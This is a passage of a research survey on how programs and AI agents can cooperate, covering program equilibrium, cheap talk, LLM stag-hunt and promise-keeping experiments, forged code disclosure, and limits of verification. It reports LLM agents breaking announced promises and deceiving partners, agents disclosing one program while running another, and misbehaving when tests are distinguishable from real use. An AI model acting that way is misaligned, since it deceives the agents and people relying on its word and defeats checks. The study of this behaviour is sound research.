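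Duclaux and colleagues also studied which programs players would choose from a set of eight, including the four in the table. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The equilibria fall into three groups: one in which both players always end up at mutual C, one in which they do so with probability 11/18, and one in which both always defect. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC at least one time in nine, and no other program appears in all of them. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common, and every population they sampled reached full cooperation. (They extend the analysis to programs that learn only part of what their opponent's code contains.)

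### Running the other program

Proofs are of little use when the opponent is a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output. A program can usually still run the network and see what it does, but if two programs each begin by running the other, neither finishes.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a solution called the ε-grounded FairBot. It plays C outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If ε is 0.05 and two such programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Eventually, after 20 runs on average, one of them plays C without running anything. Each earlier program then copies the C from the one it ran, so both players always play C.

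Grounding exposes FairBot to a small risk of exploitation. Against a program that always defects, the grounded FairBot plays C 5% of the time and gets an average payoff of 0.95, while the defector averages 1.2. The defector could have earned 3 by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is small. Like the original FairBot, the grounded version cooperates with an unconditional cooperator.

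A program that relies on proofs can cooperate with one that relies on simulation. Suppose FairBot meets the grounded version. If there is a proof that FairBot plays C, there is also a proof that the grounded version does, because it either copies FairBot or plays C without simulating it. FairBot plays C when it finds this second proof. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so both cooperate.

With three players, grounded programs may never stop running. If each program runs both of the others 95% of the time, every run starts 1.9 more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and can start at most that many levels of simulation. When it runs another program, it removes at least one number from the front of the list, so the next program has a lower limit. These programs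 can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

One of their examples also shows why a D is hard to interpret on its own. Players 2 and 3 can each play C, which gives all three players 3, or D, which gives 8 to the player who chooses it and nothing to the others. Player 1 can do nothing, or transfer 3 from player 2 to player 3 or from player 3 to player 2. If players 2 and 3 both play C and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 plays D instead, it gets 11. Player 1's penalty reduces this to 8, which is still more than 6, so deterring player 2 also requires player 3 to play D, which brings player 2 down to 5. Player 3's D therefore helps make cooperation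 stable. But if player 1 runs only player 3's program and sees it play D, it can't tell whether player 3 is punishing a defector or defected first.

### Experiments with readable strategies

In an early experiment, a 2013 tournament, people submitted programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma that could read and run one another's code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26, so luck played a large part.

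A reader ran the tournament another 100 times, and a different program came first with an average of 37.08. In the original tournament, this program had cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. The program in second place had defected against everyone, although its author wrote it to imitate its opponents and expected to meet many other imitators. The programs were too simple and too random for careful reading of their code to help much, so the tournament is weak evidence of what more capable programmers would do.

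Language models can now read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would play C in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and 84.2% when they had replaced every name in the code. This test is narrow, though, because it doesn't distinguish a program that always cooperates from one that retaliates against defectors. Both play C in every round, since an unconditional cooperator never defects.

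In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, the two programs played ten rounds of a game and could read each other's code as they played. The agents could then study the opponent's last program and write a new one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some just to maximise their payoff.

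The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that, like Tit-for-Tat, responded to the opponent's previous moves. Since repetition alone can sustain cooperation, this part of the experiment provides only weak evidence about program equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated how the three types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

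*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces source code with plain English. One player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally with the other player or keeps it all. Each player's strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents and decides whether the dictator's strategy implies sharing or taking. The payoff from an amount *v* is ln(1 + *v*), so each further unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives each player about 3.43, while taking gives the dictator about 4.11 and the other player nothing. A dictator who shares therefore gives up about 0.68, and the other player gains about five times that amount.

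Nine strategies played one another and themselves in both roles. Mirror, which shares with exactly those players that would share with it, won with a score of 59.055. A strategy that always shares scored 48.076, and one that always takes scored 40.432. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions, and two other models made the same decision in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, as with two FairBots. The language model acting as judge chose sharing, without anything like Löb's theorem to justify it. Glass attributes this choice to the judge and not to Mirror, so a different judge could in principle choose taking from the same text. The judge also carries out each document as written, so an agent cannot publish one strategy and follow another.

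The dispute about unconditional cooperators also arises in Glass's tournament. A strategy called Cooperation coalition takes from those who share with everyone, on the grounds that they support exploiters. Another, called Chivalry, takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Both are meant to protect cooperation, but they take from each other. Glass simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies spread quickly. The coalition's side won from 79.6% of the starting points, and the unconditional sharers almost disappeared. Chivalry's side won from the other 20.4%, and the unconditional sharers survived. The surviving strategies shared with one another in both cases, but the rule for treating unconditional sharers in one case was the opposite of the rule in the other.

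### Choosing what C stands for

The proofs about FairBot and DUPOC show how a program can verify that its opponent will play C, but they don't show that C is the cooperative action. As Duclaux and colleagues note, the programs don't refer to payoffs. If someone relabels the Prisoner's Dilemma so that C stands for confession and D for silence, the code and the proofs stay the same. Two DUPOCs still verify each other's C, so both confess and get 1. Two CUPODs both stay silent and get 3, so CUPOD would now be considered the cooperative program and DUPOC the uncooperative one.

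Critch and colleagues also consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, E for "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than D. Mutual C gives each player 2, mutual D gives 1 and mutual E gives 0. Playing D still betrays a partner who plays C, but it now also shows restraint compared with E. They suggest a program that plays C if it can prove that both players will play C, otherwise plays D if it can prove that both will play D, and plays E if it can prove neither. They leave open how to build it. Even if somebody does, the designer will have supplied the ranking of the three actions.

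Other games may have no obvious ranking to copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld's two service providers end up at quality level 0, with a payoff of 2 each, if they can't read each other's code. Suppose they can, and one developer writes a program that chooses 7 if it can prove that its partner will choose 7, and otherwise chooses 0. Two copies would both choose 7 and get 9 each. Another developer might write the same program with 5 in place of 7, and two copies of that would get 7 each. Each program cooperates with programs that follow the same rule, even if their code isn't identical, and each such pair is in equilibrium. But if the two different programs meet, neither can prove that the other will choose its number, so both choose 0 and get 2.

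## What messages and promises reveal about cooperation

Most agents exchange messages without ever seeing one another's source code. A coding agent that writes "I'll use your data format" may be reporting what it will do, or may be sending the message only to get its partner to start work. The partner must decide whether the message is evidence of what the sender will do, and so must an observer who wants to know whether the two are cooperating.

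### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself change the sender's payoff and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that these messages can still be informative, because the listener's response affects the speaker. In its example, Sally applies to a company that has a demanding job and an easy one. If her ability is high, the easy job would bore her, and if it is low, the demanding job would overwhelm her. She gains nothing by lying about her ability, so the company can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

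Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to do what it says. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two coding agents need to choose the same data format, "I'll use format A" passes both tests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I'll play C" fails both, because the speaker always does better with D and wants the other player to choose C whatever the speaker plans to do.

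A costly signal can be informative where cheap talk isn't, but only if sending it reduces a cooperator's payoff by less than a defector's. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player chooses C only after receiving a certain signal. Without the signal, both players choose D and get 1. Sending it gets a player who then chooses C a payoff of 3, a gain of 2, while a player who then chooses D gets 5, a gain of 4. If the signal reduced everyone's payoff equally, defectors would have more reason to send it than cooperators. To separate them, it must take less than 2 from a cooperator's payoff and more than 4 from a defector's. A coding agent might signal by writing tests for the shared interface. An agent that plans to finish its part will need those tests anyway, while one that plans to abandon the job has no other use for them.

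### Aumann's argument about the stag hunt

In the stag hunt with Aumann's payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, the message "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing. If the partner believes the message and hunts stag too, the sender gets 9 from hunting stag and only 8 from hunting hare.

Aumann argued in 1990 that the announcement is still no evidence of what a player will do. A player who intends to hunt hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other hunts hare, so this player also wants the other to hunt stag. Players will therefore announce "stag" whichever animal they intend to hunt. If you thought beforehand that your partner was 50% likely to hunt stag, you should still think so after hearing the announcement. Hunting stag is worth the risk only if that probability is above 7/8.

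Farrell replied to this argument in 1988, before Aumann's paper appeared. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, reports that Farrell thought it mattered whether a player chooses the move or the message first. A hunter who has already settled on hare loses nothing by saying "stag", so Aumann's criticism is compelling in that case. A hunter who speaks before deciding may reason that the partner now expects stag, which makes stag the better choice. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talking would help a good deal in practice.

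Charness tested this with students in Barcelona, using three versions of the stag hunt in which one player sent a written message to the other. Without messages, players hunted stag 35% of the time. When senders wrote the message before choosing a move, receivers who read "stag" hunted stag 94% of the time. When senders chose the move first, and both players knew this, players hunted stag 52% of the time after a "stag" message. The results in that condition did not differ statistically significantly from those without messages.

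One of the three versions used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. In that version, senders who wrote their message first and announced "stag" kept their word 79 times out of 89, or 89%, just above the 7/8 that a receiver needs. But students often broke their word in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same kind of message. Senders announced the cooperative move 80% of the time, while 90% of all moves were defections.

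Charness describes a less encouraging experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, in which both players announced their plans at once. They announced "stag" 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they couldn't talk. The announcements carried some information, but how much depended on the people and the procedure, so we can't use these results to judge how far to trust a program.

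Language models have also coordinated well after talking. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a four-player stag hunt. Allowing each model to broadcast one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. This doesn't test Aumann's argument, though, because hunting hare gave the same payoff whatever the others did, so a player who planned to hunt hare had nothing to gain by lying.

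### The secret handshake and its imitators

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when agents copy the more successful ones. In a population that always plays D in the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone gets 1 from each meeting. Suppose a few newcomers begin each meeting with an unusual signal, then play C with anyone who returns it and D with anyone who doesn't. They get 1 from the old defectors and 3 from one another, so they spread. Their signal is called a secret handshake. Sending it doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, so an imitator can give the signal, play D, and get 5 from each newcomer it meets. Imitators therefore spread, and mutual D returns until a new signal appears.

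In the stag hunt, the handshake can last. Newcomers to a population of hare hunters use the signal to find one another and get 9 instead of 7. An imitator that gives the signal but hunts hare gets only 8 from a newcomer. As long as more than 7/8 of those who give the signal hunt stag, imitators do worse than the stag hunters and don't spread. The threshold is the same in Aumann's game, but his argument is about what one announcement proves, while the handshake depends on how often the signal has been honest so far.

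Software agents could use a password, an agreed opening phrase, or the name of the model they run on as their handshake, but any program that has seen such a signal can copy it. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, avoids this problem by using its whole source code as the signal. An imitator that copies the code also copies the behaviour, provided it runs the code it discloses.

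El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, added an imitator to the four-player stag hunt, a model that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. Hunting stag yielded 10 if all four players did it and nothing otherwise, so it always yielded nothing with the imitator in the group. The other three models hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Models that tended to switch to hare for good after the betrayal averaged 2.42 per round, while those that tended to keep hunting stag averaged 0.45. An observer who counted stag choices would rate the persistent models as more cooperative, although their persistence helped nobody.

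Deceptive agents do best when the others can't exclude them. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave copies of the model Gemma-3-12B a neutral, benevolent or deceptive character. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players could stop cooperating with a partner that kept lying, and deceivers died out in simulated populations when agents could talk. The researchers also used a four-player game in which agents either harvest a shared resource or give up their harvest to maintain it, and nobody can exclude a free-rider. In this game, messages raised the payoff of a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents from 3.76 to 7.13 per round and lowered each benevolent agent's payoff from 2.14 to 1.38.

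### Signalling without listening

So far, the receiver has always paid attention to the message, but an observer can't assume this. Suppose two hunters both hunt stag on clear mornings and hare on foggy ones. Each calls out its choice before setting off, and neither listens to the other. Each call perfectly predicts the caller's choice and, because both hunters can see the weather, the other hunter's choice too. A record of their calls and hunts would look like flawless communication, but if someone replaced every call with a random word, both would hunt exactly as before.

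Lowe, Foerster and colleagues found something similar in trained agents in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). They distinguish positive signalling, in which a message is related to what its sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which a message changes what its receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on small games with new random payoffs in every round. Both agents saw the payoffs and could exchange messages before acting.

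The agents' messages helped predict what their senders would do next. But when Lowe and colleagues changed a message and nothing else, the receiver's choice hardly changed in 89% of the games with two actions per player, and in 99.9% of those with eight. They then repeated the training, replacing every message with a random one before delivery. The original messages still predicted their senders' actions about as well, although no agent received them.

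The correlation between the agents' messages and actions was a by-product of their design. Each agent used the same layers of its neural network to choose both. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a separate network for messages, the correlation almost disappeared.

Lowe and colleagues consider an increase in reward after adding a message channel strong evidence of communication, but that evidence is weaker when the agents are language models. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every move. In each game, both players chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often with messages than without.

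In Harmony, one of the games, the cooperative action earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player doesn't need to know its partner's plan, so the messages must have helped in some other way. Without messages, the models often switched between the two actions. Agents running Qwen 2.5 7B switched at every opportunity in 91.5% of their games across the whole experiment. Messages greatly reduced this switching, and part of the improvement may have come from having any plan in the prompt, even the agent's own.

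### Whether agents keep their promises

A designer can make promises reliable by deriving them from the agent's plans. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues did this in *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) with S#, a program that selects one of several strategies and tells its partner what it intends to do. S# typically carried out the plans it proposed, while many human players broke their promises. When players could exchange messages from a fixed list, the rate of mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#.

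Language models don't automatically have this link between plan and message. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that benevolent agents broke none of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents broke 1.1%, and deceptive agents broke 84%. The deceptive agents promised to cooperate in most rounds, whatever they were about to do, so their promises barely helped predict their moves. But the researchers had told these agents to deceive, so the 84% mostly shows that they followed instructions.

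Models also depart from their announcements when nobody tells them to deceive. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six one-shot games and told them to maximise their own outcome. The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the researchers wrote the announcements and told each model that it had made one, so the promises were not really the models' own.

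Many of the broken promises also did no harm, and a count of broken promises doesn't separate these from the harmful ones. In one game, a group suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers, and each volunteer gives up a payoff of 1. If everyone has announced that they will volunteer, one agent can back out and gain 1 without hurting anybody. The models took 72.9% of their opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of those to gain at its expense.

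In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in one game, while Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements in another. The same model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already included more than 90% of the breaches in their private plans.

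In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any single diner does better by ordering the expensive dish.

| Group | Usual announcement | Usual order | Announcements broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 |
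| GPT-5.2 and Claude together, from the fourth round | Expensive | Expensive | 0% | 2.00 |

The Llama agents almost always said the opposite of what they did, yet they achieved nearly the best result for the group. Their announcements were still informative, because anyone who knew the pattern could reverse them. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar possibility, in which Sally says "low" when her ability is high and the company understands her perfectly. The mixed group learned to be honest, and its members' ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but they were honestly announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Judging cooperation by kept promises would therefore rank the mixed group above the Llama group, even though the Llama group cooperated better.

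Agents from different developers may also disagree about what an announcement means. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, the Llama agent tended to order it, and the Claude agents then ordered the expensive one.

Messages can even increase the behaviour that researchers count as cooperative while leaving the agents worse off. Madmoun and Lahlou tested their models on a game in which agents contribute to a common pool and can pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled they were willing to cooperate.

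Agents can also cooperate without messages, as two players who follow GRIM can do by repeatedly choosing C. But mistakes are harder to repair when players can't talk. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, a random error reversed each chosen move 10% of the time, so a player couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection. One silent pair of neutral agents cooperated for the first few rounds, until one of them defected to test the other. They then retaliated out of step, one returning to C just as the other switched to D, until both defected for the rest of the game. Across all the games, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability of 0.09 when they were silent and 0.22 when they could talk.

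## When an agent's internals cannot be read or trusted

An agent that can't rely on its partner's messages might ask to see the partner's program instead, but the partner may refuse. Companies that sell access to a language model, for example, often keep its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, private. The partner may also disclose one program and run another. It could send the code of DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, while running a program that always defects. Even complete and honest disclosure may not show how the partner will behave. Anyone can download an open-weight language model, but the download is mostly a list of numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can reliably tell from these whether the model will keep an agreement.

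Solving one of these problems may not help with the others. If the company publishes its model's weights, customers still don't know whether it runs those weights or how the model will behave.

### Disclosing one program and running another

In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant argued that disclosed source code does not prove an agent's goal. An agent knows what goal it gave to an agent it built, but a stranger that sends its code as evidence of its goal could have faked the code. The participant thought the problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because an agent able to prove its good faith would also be able to fake the proof.

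This argument is only partly right. If the proof system is sound, even a liar cannot prove that a program will play C when it won't. But a liar can misrepresent which program its machine is running. Suppose a forger discloses DUPOC's code but runs a program that always defects. An honest DUPOC that reads this code plays C and gets a payoff of 0, while the forger gets 5. Two honest players get 3 each, and two forgers get 1 each. The choice between honest disclosure and forgery is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma, and disclosed code that nobody can check is cheap talk.

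Another participant replied that an agent can't be fooled about a program it runs itself. It can create the new program inside a simulated environment and inspect it there. Strangers could get a similar guarantee from a host that runs exactly the programs it receives and reports only their moves. Each agent could then submit a small program to act for it and keep the rest of its code private. But the agents would have to trust the host. The host also controls only the moves the programs make there. If the submitted programs agree that one agent will deliver some data tomorrow, the host can't make that agent deliver it.

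The original post suggested that agents could avoid the problem by building a new agent together. They would first bargain over its design, including how much weight to give each side's goals. They would then build it in a place that both could monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut themselves down. Neither would need to believe what the other disclosed about its code, because both would watch the new code being installed. They could also design the process so that any deviation by one would help the other. For instance, the new agent could serve only one side's goals if the other side failed to hand over its resources.

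The participant who had raised the problem of faked code objected that either agent might secretly fail to shut down. Gradual transfer reduces this risk, since an agent that stays on after giving up its resources can do little. But the participant also said that almost every business deal they had seen involved some cheating, and that the cheating was new every time. A procedure that needs no trust protects the agents only against the kinds of cheating its designers have thought of. The procedure also produces a single agent, so the original two cooperate only in bargaining over that agent and building it.

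### Why no procedure can check every program

Even when the code is genuine, there is a limit to what reading it can reveal. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property meets two conditions. According to course notes from Grinnell College (2022), some programs must have the property and others must lack it, and it must depend only on what a program does, so programs with the same behaviour either all have it or all lack it. "Plays C against DUPOC" meets both conditions, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

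No procedure can always finish and always correctly predict whether a program would play C against DUPOC. Suppose there were one, called Judge. Someone could then write a program, Contrarian, that runs Judge on Contrarian's own code and plays the opposite of the move Judge predicts. Judge would be wrong about Contrarian, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

An online post, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, concludes that an agent can't reliably work out how another agent makes decisions, or even how it makes its own. But the theorem rules out only methods that work for every program. One reply points out that a program consisting only of "return 0" obviously stops, although no method can tell for every program whether it stops. Another reply mentions languages such as Idris and Coq, whose automatic checks accept only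 programs that are certain to stop.

Researchers have had the same dispute about AI safety. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, traces a much-publicised paper's argument to Rice's theorem and denies that it refutes formal verification, which proves that particular systems behave as intended. Similarly, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that engineers can build provably aligned systems from verified parts.

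The theorem applies even less to real programs, because they have limited time. If every program must choose its move within a million steps, an observer can run it against a given opponent and see what it does. But checking every opponent and situation may be impractical. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably at once, even if it considers only finite hardware. A checker can still succeed by giving up one of these aims. DUPOC gives up completeness, so it fails to recognise some cooperators.

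An agent that wants partners can make itself easy to check. It might leave its dealings with them to a short program whose behavior is easy to prove, even if the rest of its code is complicated. For instance, two coding agents could let a ten-line script choose their data format. This works only if the rest of the agent can't override the script. A simple script may also be easier to exploit, so an agent that declines to use one isn't necessarily planning to defect.

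Trained neural networks are harder to check because nobody wrote the rules they follow. The online post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading one another's source code to people coordinating by looking at one another's MRI scans, and says that doing so would need much better interpretability (ways to work out what a network is doing from its internals). Size is also a problem. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that for two networks to read each other, at least one must take in a network as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

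Running the other network is easier than reading it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. Simulation could make an AI agent easier to trust, but running a network shows only what it does on the inputs tested. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can misbehave undetected on all other inputs, so testing deters misbehavior only if the player can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

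### Cooperation based on a similarity score

Agents may not need to understand each other's programs to cooperate. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, each agent learns only a single number measuring how different the two agents are. A developer, whom they call a principal, chooses a policy that turns this number into a move.

They illustrate the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual C pays 3 each, mutual D pays 1 each, and a player who exploits the other gets 4 while the other gets 0. Each principal chooses a threshold, θ, and the agent plays C if the difference it observes is no greater than θ. The observed difference is

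|θ₁ − θ₂| + *Z*

where *Z* is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, for example, they differ by 1/4. The first agent plays C if its noise is at most 1/4, and the second if its noise is at most 1/2, so they cooperate with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3. Suppose the first principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so the first agent defects 20% of the time, but the second agent also observes a larger difference and defects 10% of the time. The first agent gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from its partner's, so it averages 2.9. Lowering the threshold leaves it worse off, so this pair of policies is an equilibrium.

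With a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only that one number can sustain every outcome they could by reading each other's full source code, including the unfair ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that more natural measures exclude unfair outcomes from the best equilibria in games like this one. The measure must treat both players alike, rate copies as the most similar, and reveal little about the opponent when the difference is high. A principal whose agent earned less than its partner could then do better by copying the partner's policy, so both players get the same payoff in any Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

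They also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies in a harder Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player's action is a mathematical function and counts as more cooperative the closer it is to a target function. Each player gets −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for full mutual defection. When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. After this training the networks cooperated almost fully, but they soon unlearned part of it when they trained against each other. The result was partial cooperation in 26 of the runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

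### Disclosing private information on conditions

An agent may have a good reason to keep its program secret, even if it intends to cooperate. A purchasing agent's instructions may include the highest price it can pay, and a seller who saw that number would demand it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies the same problem using two countries that may go to war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong, and they fight if Country 2 rejects the offer.

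Suppose each side in a war loses the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value, and Country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is probably weak, it offers 0.2, and a strong Country 2 fights. On average, the war leaves Country 2 with 0.6 and Country 1 with 0.2, although a peaceful split of 0.7 and 0.3 would have been better for both.

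Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn the location of a weak point in its defences. Country 1 could then attack that point, which it wouldn't risk without knowing the location. Even if Country 2 proved its strength, Country 1 would need to offer only 0.6, which is no more than Country 2 expects from fighting. Country 2 therefore refuses inspection and goes to war.

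Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each player submit a device that can make the player's actions and disclosures depend on the other players' devices. Country 2's device might admit the inspectors only if Country 1's device is committed to offering 0.7 and leaving the weak point alone. If any player submits a different device, the others tell that player nothing and punish it. In equilibrium, players using such devices can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could get while being punished without knowing the others' secrets.

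The simplest version requires each device to recognise the exact devices it expects, as CliqueBot does, but Di Giovanni and Clifton also describe programs that don't need identical code. In either version, players can withhold information but can't lie about it, so the model shows how agents might overcome secrecy but not forgery. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack the abilities the model assumes.

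### Acting on a belief about the opponent's program

Duclaux and colleagues use a more general description of partial transparency, in which an agent learns something about its opponent's program but not everything. If Σ is a finite set of programs that the players may submit, and Δ(Σ) is the set of probability distributions over those programs, then a transparency map for player *i* is a function

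τᵢ : Σ → Δ(Σ)

When the opponent submits program π, player *i*'s program receives the distribution τᵢ(π), which is its belief about what the opponent submitted. The opponent is fully transparent if τᵢ(π) always gives π a probability of 1. If τᵢ(π) is the same for every π, it reveals nothing about which program the opponent submitted.

A program then needs a rule for acting on its belief. Duclaux and colleagues have it add up the probabilities of all the programs it would cooperate with if it knew their code. It plays C if the total is at least α, its level of caution.

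A set of three programs shows how this works. One always plays C, one always plays D, and the third is DUPOC. Duclaux and colleagues build a map by counting the opponents in the set against which two programs act differently. DUPOC differs from the unconditional cooperator against one opponent and from the unconditional defector against two, while the two unconditional programs differ from each other against all three. The opponent's real program gets a weight of 1, every other program's weight is halved for each difference from the real one, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. DUPOC would cooperate with the unconditional cooperator and with another DUPOC, so the last column adds up the probabilities of those two programs.

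| Opponent's real program | Belief: always C | Belief: always D | Belief: DUPOC | Total for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.615 | 0.077 | 0.308 | 0.923 |
| Always D | 0.091 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.273 |
| DUPOC | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.857 |

With a caution level of 0.8, two DUPOCs cooperate, because each gets a total of 0.857, which is above that level. A player who switches to the unconditional defector lowers the total to 0.273 and gets D in return, so the two DUPOCs are in equilibrium. With a caution level of 0.9, both play D, although each would play C if it knew it was facing another DUPOC. An observer could mistake this caution for hostility. A clearer signal restores cooperation, because the total rises to 0.952 if each difference divides the weight by four instead of two.

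A DUPOC with low caution can instead be exploited. In the original map, one with a caution level of 0.25 plays C against the unconditional defector, whereas a DUPOC that can read its opponent's code is never exploited.

Information about an agent can support cooperation only if it also reveals something about the agent's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but makes whatever move they want, equilibria without randomisation produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, knowing which model family an agent belongs to won't support cooperation if its owner can make it defect while it still belongs to that family.

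Their experiments used the same eight programs as their study of fully readable code. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average:

*t* = 1 − *H*(*B*|*S*) / log₂ *N*

*N* is the number of programs, and *H*(*B*|*S*) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the opponent's program *B* after the signal *S*. In one set of maps, programs looked similar if they acted alike, and in the other, they looked similar if their code had a similar structure. The table gives the lowest tested transparency at which players could cooperate fully in equilibrium.

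| Caution level | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the maps based on behaviour, with a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. At 0.48, the signal leaves about as much uncertainty as there would be among three equally likely programs, so the agents could cooperate without knowing exactly which program they faced.

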